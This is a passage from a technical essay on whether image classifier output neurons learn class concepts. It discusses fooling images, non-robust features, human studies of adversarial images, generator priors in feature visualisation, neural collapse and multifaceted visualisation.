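where $s$, between 0 and 1, measures how well the image shows a ball, and $t$ counts stretches of red stitching. A photograph of a baseball has $s = 1$ and $t = 2$, which gives 8, and three quarters of that comes from the overall form. A stitched cushion with three seams gets 3. Now let the search produce twelve rows of stitching and no ball. The logit is 12, higher than for the real baseball, and each row that someone removes lowers it by 1.

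The invented neuron reproduces the results of Nguyen and colleagues, but on photographs it relies mainly on form. Adding a ball would raise its score further, but, as with the bell pepper, it is easier for a search to add another copy of a part than to assemble the whole. Once the probability is near 100%, further changes can also barely raise it. Fooling images show that enough copies of a part can substitute for the whole, but they can't show which features determine the classification when the parts appear in ordinary numbers. Finding that out requires taking real photographs apart, as the researchers described in a later section do.

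### The space that a classifier has to fill

The researchers explain fooling images by the way a discriminative model divides the space of possible images among its classes. The model may give a class a region far larger than the part its training examples occupy. With 1,000 classes, the average region takes up a thousandth of all possible pixel arrays, and almost all of those arrays are static. This explanation does not depend on the researchers' claim about global structure.

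Confidence can be higher deep inside such a region than it is for photographs. Suppose a classifier has only two classes, cow and horse, and gives a photograph of a cow a cow logit 2 above its horse logit. Softmax converts that gap to 88% confidence in cow. If the network is roughly linear, as Goodfellow and colleagues argue, moving the image further in a direction that favours cow widens the gap in proportion to the distance moved. A gap of 4 gives 98.2% and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%, but the image need not look like any cow by then.

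If this account is right, any ordinary classifier would have fooling images, even one whose output neurons respond to whole animals in every photograph. Fooling images, like adversarial examples, would then not show how a neuron responds to realistic photographs.

The regions are not arbitrary, though. The evolved images were very diverse, and within a run those for related classes looked alike, with one kind of image for three lizards and another for three small, fluffy dogs. Szegedy and colleagues had shown that invisible changes can switch a label, so evolution could have ended with nearly the same picture for every class. The regions seem to extend from the photographs along features that the network uses, well past the point where those features still form an object.

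### Patterns that predict the class but mean nothing to people

So far an image without recognisable content has counted as an image without information about the class. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, showed that this can be wrong. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

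$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho, \qquad \rho > 0$$

It is robust if the correlation survives the most damaging small change $\delta$ that an adversary could make:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0$$

A useful but non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second. Ordinary training rewards it all the same.

To find out whether such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues altered the training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For example, they changed a picture of a dog so slightly that people still see a dog but a standard classifier classifies it as a cat, and then relabelled the picture "cat". They did this throughout the training set, so that the labels looked wrong to people, and trained a new network on the result. They then tested the new network on unaltered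 photographs with the correct labels.

The new network classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly when the researchers had picked the false labels at random, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a second version, every class had a fixed substitute (all dogs were labelled as cats, for example), and accuracy was 43.7%. This lower figure is more striking, because what people could recognise in the training images now consistently matched the wrong class. A network that relied on it would have got nearly every test photograph wrong. So the new network must have learned from the slight alterations, and what they contained also occurs in real photographs of cats.

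Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that a little recognisable information may have leaked into the alterations in the random version, but the fixed version doesn't have this weakness. They also say that adversarial examples can arise in other ways. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the name "adversarial bugs" for those that exploit only blind spots in one particular set of weights, rather than any feature of the data. All of this concerns small changes to photographs, whereas fooling images are made from scratch. The transfer between AlexNet and GoogLeNet suggests that some fooling images contain predictive patterns of this sort. The direct check would be to train a network on fooling images and test it on photographs, but nobody in these studies did that.

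Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, made something close to fooling images from real photographs. They removed the pixels that mattered least to the network's answer from each CIFAR-10 image until 5% were left. A ResNet18 classified these remnants with 94.8% accuracy, almost the same as for whole images. Four people shown such remnants got 19.2% right.

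A new network trained only on the remnants also reached about 95% on the remnants of test images. Carter and colleagues take this as proof that the leftover pixels carry real statistical signals, but that conclusion is premature because the first network had access to the whole photograph when it guided the choice of pixels. The pattern of kept and deleted pixels may itself encode the first network's answer, and a new network could learn to use that pattern. A second copy of ResNet18 that had trained on whole images classified only 25.8% of the remnants correctly. In their cleaner control experiment, networks trained on a random 5% of the pixels still reached about 51%, so scattered pixels do carry some information about the class, though much less than the 95% figure would suggest.

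Whether a neuron that uses unrecognisable patterns has a class concept depends on where the patterns come from. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes patterns that look meaningless alone but are closely connected to features people recognise from patterns that are artefacts of the dataset. A fine trace of fur, for example, belongs to the animal, while a pattern left by the cameras that happened to photograph most of the dogs is a shortcut. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people would use such features in their own classifications if they could recognise them. A class concept, as defined here, depends on whether the pattern stays with the class in pictures from other sources, not on whether people can see it.

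Ilyas and colleagues also criticise image priors for hiding such patterns. Images from a trained generator, which the next section covers, look far better, but the same criticism applies to them.

### Can people guess the class?

The description "unrecognisable" came from the researchers who made the images. Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested it in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. They showed about 200 people 48 of the pattern-based images, each with the network's label and a random label from one of the other images, and asked which label the network had given. People picked the right one 74% of the time. In another experiment, with all 48 labels on the screen, 88% of participants chose the network's label more often than chance would predict. Asking people "What is this?" instead gave a similar result.

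The 88% is a share of people, not of answers. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) calculated in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that, counted this way, about 45% of blindfolded participants would also have "agreed" with the network. The average participant chose the network's label for about 10% of the images, compared with 2% by chance. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments agreed with the network on even half the images. Agreement was no better than chance for 21 of the 48 images, while a few, such as the chain-link fence, simply showed the object.

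Dujmović and colleagues then changed the wrong answers that people could choose. For example, the network classifies an image of a glowing orange curve as a volcano, and people were offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" alongside "volcano". For ten such images, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. With random alternatives for the same images, agreement was 49.8%.

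A simple calculation shows that people could produce all these results while seeing very little in the images. Suppose half the images have a colour or shape that fits five of the 48 labels, including the network's label, and people guess among whichever of those five they are offered. Suppose the other half give no clue.

| Labels on offer | Agreement if people only guess this way | Observed |
|---|---|---|
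| The network's and one random label | 73% | 74% |
| All 48 | 11% | 10% |
| The network's and three random labels | 56% | 50% |
| The network's and three that fit equally well | 25% | 28.5% |

The match is rough, and the last two observed figures come from only ten images. But the calculation assumes that nobody recognises anything, and it still yields the 74%. Zhou and Firestone concede that people could hardly name the classes without a list of options. They compare the images to a cloud that looks like a dog but doesn't appear to be one, and point out that a classifier cannot make that distinction.

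Comparing how people and the network rank the labels is fairer than comparing the network's 99% confidence with people's 28.5%. Softmax turns a gap of 5 between two logits into more than 99%, and a similar transformation would make human votes look just as decisive. For at least three quarters of the 48 images, the label people chose most often was not the network's.

The two teams' results differ further on noise images. Zhou and Firestone used eight noise images evolved with the direct encoding, and people matched them to the right class 29% of the time, against 12.5% by chance. Many of these images contain a small object-like patch near the middle, which is visible on close inspection. Dujmović and colleagues made new noise images with a standard attack on AlexNet and on ResNet-18, and people matched none of them to the right class more often than chance. How well people guess the class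 therefore depends on how the image was made, even when the network's confidence is equally high.

### Knowing the label

A caption can change what a viewer sees in a synthesised image. In the volcano image, a viewer who reads "volcano" sees the orange curve as lava, but would see it as a lit lampshade if the caption were "table lamp". Either way the picture appears to confirm the label, and the viewer easily concludes that the image synthesised for the neuron depicts the named object. Nguyen and colleagues noticed this effect in their own images, many of which start to make sense only once the viewer knows the class.

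Nearly all published pictures from activation maximisation come with their labels, so readers look for something that fits the label and ignore the other classes that would fit equally well. It is safer to have people describe an image before they learn its class, or choose among labels of classes that share its colours and shapes. Even then, the result depends on which image they see. Dujmović and colleagues took the most and least convincing of five fooling images for each of ten classes. The network classified all of these images with the same confidence, but people agreed with it far more often than chance on the most convincing images and less often than chance on the least convincing.

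### Newer networks

Better accuracy on photographs has not removed the problem. Gupta and colleagues ran the original searches on AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. ViT-B/16 was the easiest to fool with noise. With the original number of tries, the direct encoding reached a median of 95.1% on ViT-B/16 and 28.7% on ResNet-50.

They also devised a much simpler search. It starts from a black image, gives one randomly chosen pixel a random value in one colour channel, and keeps the change if the probability of the target class rises. After 50,000 tries per class, the median confidence was 96.9% for AlexNet, 98.0% for ResNet-50 and 99.6% for ViT-B/16. The mean for ResNet-50 was only 79.5%, because confidence stayed much lower for some classes. In the typical ResNet-50 image, the search had changed around 600 pixels, little more than 1% of the total. So few pixels can hardly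 depict parts such as stitching or fox ears, so these images fit the explanation by large regions better than the idea that networks recognise objects by their parts.

Retraining did little this time. Gupta and colleagues added a fooling class but adjusted only the last layer, and with three times as many tries their search again reached medians above 97% on all three networks. Retraining clearly helped only ResNet-50 against the direct encoding, where the median fell from 79.5% to 2.6%. Because the layers below stayed frozen, the experiment shows only that reweighting existing features helps little. Training the whole network on such images might still work better.

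Gupta and colleagues call ViT-B/16 arguably the current state of the art, but the design dates from 2020. Evidence on other recent kinds of network is patchy. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023) extends the idea to CLIP by searching for a single image that matches many text prompts at once. In 2026, Pattichis and colleagues used noise to fool transformers that read digits, but those transformers are small. None of these studies tested a large image classifier released in 2025 or 2026.

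## Do realistic synthesised images show the neuron's preferences or the generator's?

In 2014 Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune inferred from their fooling images that networks tend to learn the parts of an object and ignore its global structure. Two years later Nguyen and colleagues argued against that hypothesis. They used a generator to synthesise an image for CaffeNet's "table lamp" neuron, and it showed a single, centred lamp with a shade and base. They concluded that the network captures much fine detail and global structure even at its output layer.

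CaffeNet is nearly identical to the AlexNet used in the earlier study, but the image prior was very different. *Feature Visualization* (2017), a guide to these methods, warns that learned priors give the most photorealistic images but can make it unclear what came from the network and what came from the prior.

The prior could dominate the result most simply if the generator reproduced photographs it had memorised. Nguyen and colleagues checked for this by finding the training photograph of the same class closest to each synthesised image, comparing both pixels and the activations in each of CaffeNet's eight layers. They found no sign of copying.

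### Neurons trained on altered photographs

A generator trained on ordinary photographs might produce a normal-looking bird whichever neuron the search targets. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues kept the same generator and trained three new networks with CaffeNet's architecture. Each network learned 2,000 classes, made up of the 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and an altered copy of each. For the first network's altered classes, they cut each picture into quarters and rearranged the quarters at random. For the second they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the pictures. Each network therefore had one neuron for the brambling, a kind of finch, and another for the altered brambling.

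The generator had learned only from unaltered photographs, but its images reflected the alterations. The images often showed coherent objects with realistic colours and sharp detail for neurons trained on ordinary photographs, but showed cut-up objects, false colours or washed-out detail for those trained on altered ones. The evidence consists of sample images that readers must compare by eye, without counts or ratings. Still, the samples show that the generator does not impose a natural layout, natural colours and sharp edges on every neuron's images.

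This result is weaker evidence that CaffeNet's own brambling neuron depends on the layout of the bird. In the network with shuffled quarters, training penalised the ordinary brambling neuron whenever it scored too high on a shuffled brambling, so the layout, or at least the straight seams between the quarters, became a cue for telling the two classes apart. The standard CaffeNet has no class of shuffled birds, so its training never penalised a neuron for ignoring the layout.

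A cleaner experiment would train one network only on ordinary pictures and another only on shuffled ones, then use the same generator on both. Neither network would need the layout to tell its classes apart. If the generator still produced shuffled birds for the second network, that would suggest output neurons learn the layout of their training images even when they don't need it for classification.

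### Whole buses and pieces of buses

Many of the realistic images had no clear global structure. Images for dog neurons often showed patches of fur instead of a dog on four legs, and the image for the school bus neuron showed a bus off to one side. To test whether the method or the neurons were responsible, Nguyen and colleagues split each of five classes with this problem in two, moving the canonical photographs, such as those of a whole bus, into a new class. They then used data augmentation, which makes altered copies of photographs, to bring each of these ten classes up to about 1,300 images, and trained a network on all 1,005 classes.

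The neurons for the new canonical classes produced canonical images: an entire school bus with wheels and windows, a standing Irish terrier, and a tabby cat standing and facing the viewer. The neurons for the remaining photographs produced much the same incomplete or off-centre images as before. Canonical photographs had been rare in the five original classes and more common in five other classes whose neurons already produced canonical images.

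| Images usually not canonical | Canonical photographs | Images often canonical | Canonical photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 2% | Joystick | 19% |
| Tabby cat | 3% | Lipstick | 29% |
| Irish terrier | 4% | Table lamp | 31% |
| Hartebeest | 6% | Beacon | 39% |
| Cup | 18% | Brambling | 49% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a neuron produces non-canonical images when its training photographs are diverse. The table fits this overall, though cup and joystick are only one percentage point apart and only one of them produces non-canonical images.

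The split also changed what the neurons had to learn. Both bus classes contained yellow paint and black stripes, so the best way to tell them apart was by whether the photograph showed the whole bus in a standard view. The canonical class had only 26 photographs (2% of 1,300). The network was therefore trained on about 50 versions of each, and the neuron for that class may have learned those particular pictures.

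The experiment shows that the generator can draw a whole bus when one strongly activates the neuron, so an inability to draw whole buses doesn't explain the incomplete ones it produced for the original neuron. This may not hold for every object. Nguyen and colleagues found that their method draws the faces of people and animals poorly when it targets hidden neurons, so a missing face is weak evidence that a neuron doesn't respond to faces.

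### Details that make no difference to the neuron

Both experiments set neurons up to respond strongly to something unusual, and the generator's images showed it. A realistic detail in an ordinary image is harder to interpret because the generator may add it by default.

Take an invented generator that gives visible legs to 90% of its dogs. Suppose the search maximises the logit plus the log probability of the image under the generator, and that legs change the logit of a dog neuron by $w$. Legs then appear in the best image if

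$$w + \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} > 0, \qquad \text{that is, if } w > -2.2$$

The table compares four such neurons. The third column shows the result of drawing many dogs by the sampling method described earlier, with $\beta = 1$, instead of looking for the best one. This sampling multiplies the generator's own odds of legs, 9 to 1, by $e^w$.

| Effect of legs on the logit ($w$) | Legs in the best image? | Sampled dogs with legs | Change in logit if legs are removed |
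|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | yes | 98.5% | −2 |
| 0 | yes | 90.0% | 0 |
| −1 | yes | 76.8% | +1 |
| −3 | no | 30.9% | no legs to remove |

The altered classes resemble the bottom row, where the neuron's preference is strong enough to outweigh the generator's bias. But the best image has legs in every other row, including one where legs don't affect the score and one where they lower it. So the 2016 experiments show that the generator does not override the neuron, but not that the neuron requires every realistic detail in its image.

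The 2016 generator doesn't assign probabilities to images, but its training had a similar effect. It learned to reconstruct photographs from the activations in CaffeNet's sixth layer, and only one more layer lies between these activations and the output neurons. The search therefore comes close to finding the sixth-layer activations that give the highest logit and then generating the sort of photograph that usually produces them. If photographs with those activations usually show a lamp base, the generator is likely to draw one, even if the base adds nothing to the logit.

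### How much image quality reveals

The same generator produced worse images for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 than for CaffeNet, although both are more accurate classifiers. Their images should have been at least as good as CaffeNet's if realism came mainly from what the output neuron had learned. Either the generator suits networks built like CaffeNet, or the search works less well in deeper networks.

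Nguyen and colleagues' tests on other datasets slightly favour the idea that the generator suits networks built like CaffeNet. The generator, trained only on ImageNet, worked well with an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 types of place. It worked less well with a heavily modified CaffeNet trained to recognise human actions in video frames, although those frames also look less like ImageNet photographs. Under either explanation, a blurry or fragmented image for a ResNet neuron doesn't mean that the neuron has learned less about its class than CaffeNet's has.

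Another difficulty is that Nguyen and colleagues chose their settings to produce good-looking images. Coherent structure is part of what makes an image look good, so this choice favoured the property they then presented as a finding about the network. A researcher could avoid this problem by choosing the settings on one group of neurons and drawing conclusions from another.

A network can generalise poorly and still yield recognisable synthesised images. Nguyen and colleagues trained one network on 10% of the ImageNet training images and another on 25%, until each classified all of its own training images correctly. These overfitted networks classified only 20.2% and 31.5% of the unseen validation images correctly, compared with 57.4% for a network trained on all the training images. The images synthesised for the overfitted networks were worse than those for the third network, but still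 recognisable.

Nguyen and colleagues take the difference in quality as support for a link between image quality and accuracy. But the link is loose if a network that misclassifies four out of five new photographs can still yield recognisable images. Its accuracy of 20.2% is about 200 times better than guessing among 1,000 classes, so its output neurons had certainly learned something about their classes. However, they did not respond reliably to new members of those classes, as a neuron that has learned a class concept must, and this failure was hard to see in the images.

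Within a single network, images for the 15 output neurons with the lowest class accuracy also looked as good as those for the 15 with the highest. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the low scores to pairs of nearly identical classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

### Changing the classifier and keeping the generator

A direct way to measure how much the generator contributes is to pair it with a classifier that has random weights. If the resulting lamps and birds were equally coherent, their coherence would have to come from the generator. Nguyen and colleagues did something similar when they synthesised images for snapshots of a CaffeNet taken every 10,000 training steps. The images were blurry at first and grew clearer as accuracy rose over the first 200,000 steps. Images for the "swimming trunks" neuron initially showed people against a blue ocean, and the trunks became the main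 subject only at around 300,000 steps. Since the generator stayed the same, these changes must have come from the classifier.

Randomising the whole network tests the classifier, but a claim about one output neuron needs a more specific control. A researcher can keep the rest of the trained network and replace only that neuron's weights with random ones of similar size. This baseline is demanding because *Feature Visualization* reports that random mixtures of neurons in a trained network often produce interpretable images, though less often than single neurons do. If the random output neuron also yields a well-formed object, the object's form is no evidence about the weights that the real neuron learned.

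In *Visualizing Transfer Learning*, Szabó, Katona and colleagues (2020) used StyleGAN2, a generator trained on faces, as the image prior in a search for faces that strongly activate a trained neuron. The neuron was a channel in the top convolutional layer of a network that recognises facial attributes, not an output neuron. They reversed the signs of its largest weights one at a time, up to 39 in total, and repeated the search after each reversal. Most reversals changed the synthesised face little, but a few changed it considerably. Eventually the search could no longer move away from its starting point, the generator's average face.

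That average face is the baseline for all the other images. It looks realistic, and a viewer who didn't know about the damage might take it for the channel's preferred face. The changes that made little difference also matter, because a face that stays the same when the sign of a large weight flips reveals little about that weight.

The same researchers also synthesised images for these channels without the generator. The two kinds of image often shared distinctive facial features, which supports the idea that those features came from the network. But some details that recurred across runs, such as the apparent gender of the face, turned out to be artefacts. Repeating a search with the same generator therefore can't show that a detail comes from the neuron, because the generator may add the same detail every time.

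### Using the generator without the classifier

Another control is to see what the generator produces when no neuron guides it. In the invented example, 90% of the generator's dogs have legs without guidance, so the share with legs under guidance is informative only if it differs from 90%. This control is easy to run for a diffusion model. Zhou and colleagues generated 2,000 images without guidance and 2,000 at each of several guidance strengths, for one internal feature of DINOv3. The feature's average activation was 0.001 without guidance and reached 16.2 with strong guidance. By their measure, the distance between two unguided sets of images was 0.3, and the distance between the unguided set and the most strongly guided set was 64.7. The feature clearly changed what the generator produced, but finding out which details it changed would require counting them in both sets, because the measure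 gives only an overall distance.

The 2016 generator is harder to test this way because it has no natural procedure for drawing random images. One could instead feed it the sixth-layer activations of randomly chosen photographs of the class and see which details it adds or tidies up.

The control matters most for methods that use text. *DEXTER* (2025) describes a search for a prompt that makes a pretrained diffusion model generate images that a classifier assigns to a given class with high probability. A diffusion model prompted with "lawn mower" can draw wheels, a handle and a lawn without any classifier, so the right baseline is images generated from the class name alone. When Zhou and colleagues tried this method on a DINOv3 feature, the best image reached an activation of only 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. They warn that such a search can settle on plausible images that don't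 reflect the feature. For an output neuron, the class name makes a suitable prompt easier to find, but it also lets the diffusion model supply the rest of the image.

In another experiment, they guided the diffusion model with both a DINOv3 feature and a text prompt describing a great white shark. As they increased the weight of the prompt, the content of the images changed drastically, but the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. A deliberate prompt influences an image much more strongly than a generator's ordinary habits do, but a high activation evidently leaves much of the image undetermined.

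### Removing one detail at a time

The most direct test, based on the last column of the table of dogs, is to remove one detail from a synthesised image and record how the neuron's logit and the rival logits change. For the lawn mower, a researcher could remove the grass, the wheels and the handle in turn, restoring each before removing the next. To check the claim about global structure, the researcher could rearrange the parts of the table lamp without removing any. If the logit hardly fell, the neuron's response would not depend on the lamp's overall form, even if the generator had drawn that form well.

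The test should use logits because a probability near 100% can barely move even when the logit changes a lot. Painting over the wheels creates an unfamiliar patch with new edges, which may lower the logit by itself, so the researcher should also cover a patch of the same size elsewhere for comparison. The remaining details can also make up for a missing one, so removing one leg may not change the logit if three remain, even when the neuron depends on legs. Editing the generator's code instead of the pixels avoids the unnatural patch but usually changes other parts of the picture too.

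### The generator's settings

Work published in 2026 shows that a generator's settings can change both how realistic an image looks and how a classifier labels it. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied truncation, a common setting that pulls a generator's code $w$ towards the average code $\bar{w}$:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w}), \qquad 0 < \psi \le 1$$

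Setting $\psi = 1$ leaves the code unchanged. Lower values usually give more realistic but less varied images. The team used StyleGAN2 generators to make images that a classifier mislabels, and two people judged whether each image was a valid example of its intended class. For handwritten digits, the judges accepted 11 of 25 images at $\psi = 1$, 20 at $\psi = 0.6$ and 17 at $\psi = 0.5$. The average perceptual distance between accepted images, a measure of their variety, fell from 0.194 to 0.152 and then 0.143.

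In another test they kept the code fixed and lowered only $\psi$ until the classifier changed its answer. At $\psi = 1$, one code produced an image that the classifier assigned to the intended class but people rejected. At $\psi = 0.55$, people accepted the image but the classifier assigned it to a different class. With small pictures of clothing, they needed only 93 starting codes to find 25 images that changed the classifier's answer, and the judges accepted all 25 as valid.

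These results show that adjusting a generator for realism can also change the classifier's response, so researchers who pick the most natural-looking setting should report the logits at several settings. The results don't show how often truncation changes an answer in general, because the team was looking for errors and used small images and simple classifiers.

Greater realism can also come with a weaker response. *Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of generating images to excite regions of the human visual cortex. The paper's own method gave more realistic images for all seven regions compared, but for three of them it raised the predicted activity less than the older method did.

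The strength of the guidance can even change what a feature appears to respond to. Zhou and colleagues arranged the sampled images for one DINOv3 feature by activation. Images with lower activation showed green, court-like surfaces and line markings, often without a clear ball. A tennis ball appeared consistently in the images with the highest activation, with more varied surroundings. Someone who looked only at the strongest images would have concluded that the feature responds to tennis balls and missed its response to the court.

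## Does one output neuron cover the variety within its class?

The images that activate a neuron most strongly may not include every kind of image that activates it, and most classes contain many kinds. Bell peppers may be red, green or yellow, and whole, sliced or stuffed. A bell pepper neuron that has learned a class concept should respond strongly to all of them, although its output is a single number.

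### How one number can serve many kinds of image

Suppose the bell pepper neuron uses only two features and has the weights $w = (2, -1)$. A red pepper with features $(3, 1)$ gets a logit of $2 \cdot 3 - 1 = 5$. A green pepper with features $(4, 3)$ gets $2 \cdot 4 - 3 = 5$. The features differ by $d = (1, 2)$, and $w \cdot d = 2 - 2 = 0$, which means that the change is at right angles to $w$. Any such change leaves the logit as it was, however large the change:

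$$w \cdot (h + d) + b = w \cdot h + b \quad \text{whenever} \quad w \cdot d = 0$$

ResNet-50 computes its logits from 2,048 features, so the features can vary in 2,047 independent directions without changing a given logit. Keeping all 1,000 logits fixed still leaves at least 1,048 directions. One output neuron can therefore give the same score to images whose features differ in many ways.

A constant logit doesn't guarantee a constant label, though. If a cucumber neuron has the weights $(0, 2)$, its logit is 2 for the red pepper and 6 for the green one. The network then labels the green pepper a cucumber, although the bell pepper neuron responds to both peppers equally. Equal logits aren't necessary either. If the bell pepper neuron's logit were 12 for red peppers and 8 for green ones, the network would label both correctly as long as no other logit exceeded 4.

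*Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN* (Wei, Zhou and colleagues, 2015) describes a property that also limits the last layer. If two sets of features both get the same top label, so does any mixture of the two. Suppose red peppers have the features $(4, 0)$, green peppers $(0, 4)$ and tomatoes $(2, 2)$, exactly halfway between. No choice of output weights can label all three correctly. The layers below therefore have to arrange the features so that no other class lies between the kinds of pepper.

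### Absorbed early or ignored late

Two networks can give red and green peppers the same logit for different reasons:

| Where the colour disappears | Features of red pepper | Features of green pepper | Bell pepper logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier layers absorb it | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | 5 and 5 |
| The last layer ignores it | (3, 1) | (4, 3) | 5 and 5 |

If the earlier layers remove the colour difference between the two peppers, every output neuron gives both the same score. If only the bell pepper neuron is insensitive to colour, the cucumber neuron can still respond to the difference.

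Long training pushes networks towards absorbing variety early, as Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) found in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They kept training networks that already classified practically all their training images correctly, and tracked the features of those images. Write $\mu_c$ for the average features of class $c$ and $\mu_G$ for the average over all classes. As training continued, four things happened:

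- The features of images in the same class moved closer and closer to $\mu_c$.
- The vectors $\mu_c - \mu_G$ approached equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as possible.
- Each output neuron's weights $w_c$ came to point in the same direction as $\mu_c - \mu_G$.
- The network's label increasingly matched the class whose average was nearest to the image's features.

Papyan and colleagues call this neural collapse. With $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two of the centred averages approaches $-1/(C-1)$, which corresponds to an angle of 120° for three classes and almost exactly 90° for 1,000. They observed this tendency in three kinds of network on seven datasets, including ImageNet.

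If the collapse were complete, all the peppers in the training set would have the same features, so no variety would reach the last layer. But we can infer little from this about new peppers. One of their ImageNet networks, a ResNet-152, classified at least 99.6% of its training images correctly but only 64% of the test images. It nearly always chooses the class whose average features are nearest to the image's, so most of the misclassified images must lie closer to the average of a wrong class than to that of their own. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirms the collapse on training images but reports that it did not extend to test images for a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. Collapse is also a matter of degree, as *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) points out, and it begins before the network has fitted all its training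 images.

Collapse also doesn't show that a network has learned a good rule. With enough training, the network that told stars from moons by their position could map all the stars to one point without using their shape.

### Searching for facets

Starting activation maximisation from different random images rarely reveals a second facet, so researchers have steered the search in other ways. Wei and colleagues switched off some of the network's neurons. In the network they studied, a hidden neuron outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative, so each photograph activates only some of the neurons. They sorted the photographs of a class into styles by their features in the layer below the output neurons, then restricted the search to the neurons that belonged to one style. The resulting images for "orange" and "pool table" differed visibly between styles.

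Another experiment restricted the search to parts of the last convolutional layer, which retains information about position. The images for a terrier class showed dog heads everywhere, while those for "monastery" showed domes at the top, windows in the middle and doors at the bottom.

Switching off neurons alters the network, so these images show ways the logit could rise. Testing whether a style excites the actual output neuron requires running the finished image through the complete network. The image prior also contributed to the styles. For class images, Wei and colleagues pulled each small patch towards similar patches from real photographs of the same class, so some of the natural colour came from those photographs.

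Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, left the network (CaffeNet) intact and changed the starting image instead:

1. Run the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class through the network and record the 4,096 activations in the layer just below the output neurons.
2. Compress each list of activations to two numbers in a way that keeps similar photographs close together.
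3. Divide the photographs into ten clusters.
4. For each cluster, average the 15 photographs nearest its centre, pixel by pixel.
5. Run activation maximisation on the output neuron, starting from each of these averages.

For the bell pepper neuron, this method produced a single red pepper on a white background, groups of red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant and on a cutting board. For "movie theater" it produced rows of seats and the outside of the building at night. The clusters also show that colour differences remain in the layer below the output neurons, at least in CaffeNet. If earlier layers had removed them, the clustering could not have separated red peppers from green ones.

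Some of the images for "grocery store" resembled rows of fruit, and the network gave "custard apple" or "fig" a higher probability than "grocery store". These images excited the grocery store neuron but excited a rival neuron more, as with the green pepper and the cucumber neuron. The researchers chose ten clusters in advance, so the number of images doesn't show how many facets a neuron has, and a neuron with three facets would still have produced ten images.

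### What the starting image supplies

The toy neuron shows why the search tends to keep the facet it starts from. Suppose now that the two features are properties of the image that the search can change directly. The gradient of the logit is then $(2, -1)$ everywhere, and the search goes as follows with a step size of 1.

| Step | From the red average | From the green average | Logit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
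| 0 | (3, 1) | (4, 3) | 5 |
| 1 | (5, 0) | (6, 2) | 10 |
| 2 | (7, −1) | (8, 1) | 15 |

The two images differ by $(1, 2)$ both before and after the search. The search changes only what affects the logit, so everything else stays as it was in the starting image. In a deep network the gradient varies from image to image, so the difference may grow or shrink, but the search still tends to preserve features that don't affect the logit.

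Red and green results with equally high logits show that the neuron responds equally strongly to peppers of either colour, but not that it has learned which colours peppers come in. A neuron that ignored colour would give the same results, and would also leave a blue pepper blue. One could test this by starting the search from the average image recoloured blue. If the search turned the pepper red or green, the colour would have come from the network.

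In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, the starting image could supply a facet of the class, but it didn't always determine the result. When the search for "milk can" began without an average image, it produced a can without a relevant setting. When it began with an average that contained a blurry brown surface, it produced a can on a table. For "fishing reel", a search that started from a photograph of a fish added more fish instead of reels. But the ostrich neuron yielded ostriches even from an average of photographs that showed mostly wild dogs, cows and giraffes. Photographs enter the search directly here, as well as influencing the images through training, which was their only influence in the earlier experiment that split the school bus class.

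One of the ten bell pepper clusters contained stuffed peppers, and the search did not reproduce them. In a separate test, a search that started from a photograph of a stuffed or cut-open pepper also seemed to produce a whole one. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network may never have connected the stuffing with peppers. They also suggest that stuffed and whole peppers may share so many features, such as shiny skin, that the search moves from one to the other, or that the search favours whole peppers because they are more common.

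None of these explanations means that the neuron fails on stuffed peppers. If whole peppers get a logit of 12, stuffed ones 10 and the highest-scoring rival class 4, the neuron covers both kinds, but a search for the highest logit will still tend to turn a stuffed pepper into a whole one. The direct test, which needs no synthesis, is to compare the neuron's logits for photographs of stuffed and whole peppers, then check whether both exceed the logits of rival classes.

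### Optimising for difference

Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, made variety part of the objective. They synthesised a batch of images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ together and maximised

$$\sum_i a(x_i) + \alpha \sum_i \log P(x_i) + \lambda \min_{i \ne j} d(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $a$ is the neuron's activation, $P$ is the probability of the image under a generative model, and $d$ is the distance between the activations that two images produce in the preceding layer. The method uses the smallest distance in the batch, because two groups of nearly identical images could have a large average distance. It sets $\lambda$ to the largest value that keeps the average activation above 90% of its maximum.

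They first tried this on a model of a cell in the visual cortex that responds to stripes of one orientation. The model cell responds at more than 80% of its maximum wherever the stripes fall, but slightly more strongly at one position than at the rest. Without the distance term, four of six searches ended at that position, which would have made the cell look like a detector of stripes in one particular place. With the distance term, the images covered the positions evenly.

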